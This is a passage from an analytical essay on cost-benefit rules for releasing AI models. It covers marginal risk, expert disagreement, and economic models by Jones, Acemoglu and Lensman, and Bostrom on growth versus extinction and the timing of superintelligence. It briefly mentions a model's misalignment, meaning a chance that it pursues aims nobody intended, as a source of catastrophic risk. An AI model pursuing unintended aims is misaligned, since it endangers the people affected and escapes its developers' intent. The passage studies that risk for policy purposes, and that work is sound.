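The 0.009% limit applies to the risk that a release adds. If rivals would supply 80% of both the risk and the benefit anyway, a model with a total risk of 0.04% adds only 0.008%, and the developer can go ahead. Comparing the total risk of 0.04% with the marginal benefit would wrongly stop the release. Comparing the marginal risk with the whole $44 billion would make the opposite mistake and allow a total risk of up to 0.22%, five times the correct limit.

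The two shares can also differ. Someone who wants help with a weapon will probably choose the AI model with the weakest safeguards, so a well-protected model may add very little to the risk of misuse. If rivals would supply 95% of that risk, the developer could accept a total of almost 0.18%. But each new model also brings its own risk of misalignment, the chance that it will pursue aims nobody intended, and a rival's model doesn't remove that risk. If rivals would supply none of it, the limit on the model's total risk stays at 0.009%. A developer therefore needs to make a separate comparison for each danger and keep the sum of the added risks within the limit.

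It is also hard to predict what would happen without the release. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies count the AI systems they expect from competitors when judging how much risk their own would add, each may behave recklessly partly because it thinks the others will. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1% whether one or both of two developers release a model. Each expects the other to release and correctly calculates that its own release adds no risk, so both go ahead and together create the entire 1% risk.

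A regulator that could stop both developers should compare the full 1% risk with all the benefits the two models would bring. Marginal figures are right only for a decision-maker who can't influence what the others do. A developer that lobbies governments or hopes that rivals will copy its safety practices, as Anthropic does, has some influence and can't treat its rivals' behaviour as fixed.

Measuring each release against the one before also lets risk accumulate, a problem Ziosi and colleagues compare to boiling a frog. If ten releases in a row each add 0.04%, every one is below the 0.044% limit, but the total risk rises by about 0.4%.

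### When does correcting the benefit change the decision?

The table shows what a risk-neutral decision-maker would do with four different estimates of the added risk.

| Estimated added risk | Claim at face value (limit 0.1%) | Claim cut to 44% (limit 0.044%) | Rivals' share removed too (limit 0.009%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | Release | Release | Release |
| 0.02% | Release | Release | Hold back |
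| 0.06% | Release | Hold back | Hold back |
| Experts' estimates range from 0.0001% to 1% | Hold back | Hold back | Hold back |

In the middle two rows, the deployment decision depends on whether the benefit claim is corrected, so better evidence about the benefit would be valuable. In the first row, the risk is so low that even a modest benefit is enough to justify deployment.

In the last row, five equally credible experts put the risk at 0.0001%, 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%. The average is 0.22%, above every limit in the table, and the highest estimate accounts for nine-tenths of it. Without that estimate, the average would be 0.028%, and the release would pass the first two tests. Including or excluding one expert therefore changes the average eightfold, almost as much as both benefit corrections change the limit. When experts disagree this much, money would probably be better spent on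 research into the risk than on a trial to measure the benefit precisely.

The reason for discounting a benefit claim also affects the risk estimate. If an assessor lowers the estimated benefit because the AI model is less capable than its developer says, the model is probably less dangerous too, and the risk estimate should fall. But if the benefit is small because hospitals won't reorganise their clinics around the model, its ability to help an attacker is unchanged. Many of the shortfalls in scribes and coding tools seem to be of this second kind.

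### When does uncertainty about the benefit matter?

For a risk-neutral decision-maker who chooses once and can't revise the choice, only the average benefit matters. A guaranteed $44 billion and a 10% chance of $440 billion justify the same added risk. In other cases, the spread around the average matters for three reasons.

The first is irreversibility. If the developer can wait for evidence but can't undo a release, waiting may be worth more than releasing, as with the treatments that NICE might allow only in research.

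The second is risk aversion. The tenth extra trillion dollars would probably improve people's lives less than the first, so a small chance of an enormous gain is worth less than its expected dollar value.

The same capability may produce both the benefit and the harm. An AI model that can design a cure may also be able to design a virus. Anyone who uses the benefit from a scenario in which the model is brilliant should also use the risk from that scenario. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being brilliant, in which case it brings $1 trillion in benefits and a 2% risk of a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion. Otherwise it brings neither. The average benefit is $100 billion, which would justify a risk of 0.1%, but the average risk is 0.2%. A developer that compared the trillion-dollar benefit with the average risk would wrongly conclude that its model was worth releasing.

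### Growth against extinction

Two economic models put these ideas into practice. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to run it. Jones puts the value of a year of life for an average American at around $250,000, about six times what that person consumes in a year. Running the AI for longer is worthwhile as long as:

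yearly extinction risk × value of a year of life < yearly growth

At the start, life is worth six times yearly consumption, so with a 1% risk the left side is 1% × 6, or 6%, and society should go ahead. If the risk were 2%, the left side would be 12% and society should never switch the AI on. Society should also reject AI at a 1% risk if it delivered only 44% of the promised growth, or 4.4% a year.

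As people become richer, a year of life becomes more valuable relative to extra consumption, so at some point society should stop running the AI. The right time depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, society should run the AI for 40 years. People would then be 55 times richer, but only if they survived a one in three chance of extinction. If consumption loses value somewhat faster, so that satisfaction has an upper limit, society should stop after four and a half years, when people would be 57% richer and would have taken a 4% risk of extinction. Jones calls the yearly risk figures "completely made up", so these results only illustrate how the trade-off works.

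The second version of the model calculates the largest one-time risk of extinction that society should accept in return for a permanent gain. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The columns show different benefits that AI might bring.

| How fast extra consumption loses value | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
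| Slowly (risk aversion of about 1) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Faster (risk aversion of 2) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Faster still (risk aversion of 3) | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the lower two rows, even infinite wealth justifies only slightly more risk than 10% growth does, because people who are already rich gain little from more money. Longer lives justify far more risk, because the benefit, like the potential loss, is in years of life.

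This affects which benefit claims most need checking. In the middle row, if AI delivers only 44% of the extra growth, the acceptable risk falls from 4.9% to about 3.5%. If AI delivers all the growth but only 44% of the promised cut in deaths, the acceptable risk falls from 29% to about 15%. The case for accepting a large risk depends mostly on the claim that AI will greatly lengthen lives, and trials of current AI products have not come close to testing that claim.

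Jones's model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies like the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people think extinction is worse, which would justify lower limits on acceptable risk. The model also gives society no way to make the AI safer first. Houlden's extension, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024), adds the option of pausing while safety improves. Houlden corrected a coding error in August 2025, and the new results include cases in which a pause is best.

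Jones's 2025 paper estimates how much to spend on reducing extinction risk from AI. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than a year of economic output per person. In the main example, AI poses a 1% extinction risk over the next decade and spending could remove up to half of it. The ideal amount to spend is then almost 16% of US output each year, even if Americans care nothing for future generations. Across many simulations, the ideal amount averages more than 8%, though it is zero in some where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4% of output in response to COVID-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3%. Many safeguards that look expensive relative to a developer's revenue would be cheap by this standard.

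### Why a larger benefit can justify slower adoption

In Jones's model, a larger benefit always justifies accepting more risk. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) reach a different result in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. They model an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch to a new technology whose productivity grows faster than that of the old one. The technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some sectors will be unable to switch back, and they will suffer damage in proportion to how productive the technology has become.

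Each year without a disaster is slight evidence that a new technology is safe. Suppose people initially see a 10% chance that the technology is disastrous, and that if it is, a disaster has a 5% chance of appearing each year. After ten years without one, their estimate should have fallen only to about 6%. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore find that society should adopt the technology gradually, starting in the sectors where it could do the least damage and speeding up once people are fairly sure it is safe. This holds even for a risk-neutral decision-maker, because the caution comes entirely from irreversibility.

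Faster growth makes the new technology more attractive, but it also makes a disaster worse, and the second effect can be larger. Suppose the new technology is 50% more productive than the old one, half the sectors using it would be stuck with it after a disaster, and people discount the future by 5% a year. If the old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 3%, a sector should switch when the yearly damage from a disaster would be less than 3.2 times its output. If the new technology grows by 4%, the cut-off drops to 2.1 times, so fewer sectors should switch.

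Growth also widens the new technology's lead over time, which can favour faster adoption at first, but after a certain point the precautionary effect outweighs this. Very fast growth makes a short delay matter less, because most of the benefit lies far in the future.

Acemoglu and Lensman disagree with Jones because they assume that the damage from a catastrophe grows with the benefit, while Jones holds it fixed on the grounds that nothing is worse than everyone dying. Their assumption seems reasonable for disinformation or cyberattacks, which become more harmful as AI becomes more capable. It fits a specialised medical tool less well, if developers can improve the tool without making it more dangerous. Someone who claims a huge benefit from frontier AI should therefore say whether the capability that produces it would also make the worst outcome worse.

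Learning in their model also doesn't depend on how many sectors use the technology. This is a simplification, because some harms of an AI system, like the rare side effects of a drug, may appear only in widespread use. Wider adoption would then bring evidence sooner, which is a reason to move somewhat faster in sectors that could easily switch back.

Companies in this model adopt the technology too quickly if they bear only part of the damage it causes. Acemoglu and Lensman show that taxes tailored to each sector could correct this. If the government can't tailor its rules, banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough can still help. The economist Joshua Gans finds that in many scenarios, holding companies liable after harm occurs works better than restricting them beforehand. That is plausible for moderate harms, but a company worth $1.5 trillion, as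 Anthropic was when it sold shares in November, could pay at most 1.5% of a $100 trillion loss, and nobody could collect damages after an extinction.

### The cost of delay

About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing. If advanced AI could prevent many of those deaths, every month of delay would also lead to avoidable deaths. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most detailed version of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for an illness that will otherwise be fatal.

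The simplest calculation assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and at that death rate the average person would live another 1,400 years. Launching it immediately raises life expectancy if:

(1 − risk that everyone dies) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%, but that limit depends almost entirely on the claimed benefit. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life instead of 1,360, the limit would be 33%.

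The real choice is usually between launching now and launching later, so Bostrom adds a risk that falls each year as safety research progresses. The best delay is:

delay = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of an immediate launch, r is the rate at which safety research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence (1 in 40 and 1 in 1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, the best time to launch is now. The table shows the formula's results for nine cases.

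| Risk of launching now | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years |

The strangest result may be the one in the bottom left cell, where people should launch at once despite a 50% chance of killing everyone, because research is so slow that too many of them would die waiting for it.

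More elaborate versions of the calculations put a lower value on distant years and include some risk aversion, which generally lengthens the delays. Bostrom also expects safety research to progress fastest once people can study a finished system. He therefore advises developing superintelligence quickly and then perhaps pausing for months or a few years before deploying it widely, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Poorly designed pauses could do harm, for instance by moving development to less careful countries or becoming permanent. Bostrom does not treat the calculations as support for any particular policy.

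In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly an argument for rushing, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's reasoning implies that older people should be more eager for an early launch because they have less time to wait, but Häggström, who is 58, is more worried that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

One weakness of the basic calculation is that it counts only average years of life. Bostrom notes that the 97% could also stand for the share of people who die at launch. The formula would then justify killing 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, which almost everybody would consider monstrous. A rule for weighing benefits against risks therefore needs to limit the harm it allows to those who lose out.

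The calculation also leaves out everyone who might be born later. In his introduction to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom acknowledges that an overall judgement would have to include other important factors. In an online discussion of the paper, he describes the focus on existing people as possibly one component of a more plausible ethical view. He also agrees that people have preferences that a count of life-years misses, such as wanting the world not to end. Studying one consideration at a time is reasonable, but it means the 97% figure can't settle whether to launch.

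The argument is also much weaker for an actual release than for superintelligence in general. Suppose a six-month delay to the whole field postponed medical advances that would prevent a tenth of all deaths. About 3 million more people would die, but the delay would still be worthwhile, counting only people alive today, if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than about 0.04 percentage points. Delaying a single company's model would cause far fewer deaths, because rivals' models would remain available and new treatments would still need clinical trials. A developer that cites deaths from disease as a reason to release its model should estimate how many of those deaths the release would prevent.

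Some of the medical benefit might also come without a general release, if medical researchers used a restricted or specialised AI model while the public waited. Bostrom accepts that if anti-ageing treatments arrived before superintelligence, it could make sense to wait considerably longer. The medical benefit, which is the strongest one claimed for advanced AI, is therefore also a reason to look for a safer way to obtain it.

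### Consent and fairness

The surgery comparison fails because a patient can consent to the risk, but no developer could get consent from 8 billion people. Koessler and colleagues note that consent from those affected can itself be a criterion for accepting a risk. If everyone had a veto, though, one refusal would stop any technology that puts outsiders at risk. Elected governments can consent on people's behalf, and regulators can hold public consultations before setting limits. Both are imperfect substitutes, but they involve more of the people at risk than a decision by a company's executives.

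People who consume different amounts would also reasonably accept different levels of risk. In Jones's first model, with a risk aversion of 2, someone with average American consumption would accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 1.7% in return for 10% growth. Someone who consumes half as much would accept 4%, because extra income would improve their life more. Someone who consumes twice as much would accept only 0.8%.

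Whether poor people should welcome the gamble depends on how much they themselves would gain. They would accept a 4% risk of catastrophe only if their own consumption grew by 10% a year. If most of the gains went to others and their consumption grew by 2%, their limit would fall to 0.8%, the same as the rich person's, though the catastrophe would affect them just as badly. A developer or government that wants to justify a risk to everyone should therefore show who would receive the benefit as well as its total size.

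Economists sometimes defend an unequal policy by arguing that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers. That defence fails for catastrophic risk unless compensation comes first, because people who have died can't be compensated. A government could, for example, tax AI profits in advance and spend the money on health care in countries that bear the risk but get little of the benefit.

The people deciding whether to deploy AI may be unusually willing to take risks. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, found that accepting a risk of a few per cent could easily be rational for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more. So better safety techniques may not always reduce the risk, because they may persuade such people to deploy sooner. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ideally set the risk limits, since they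 have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies.

National regulators have a milder version of the same problem. Suppose an American regulator expects a release to bring $100 billion to the United States and considers only American losses. The country has about 4% of the world's population, so it might bear $4 trillion of a $100 trillion catastrophe. The regulator would then accept an added risk of up to 2.5%, which is 25 times the limit for the world as a whole.
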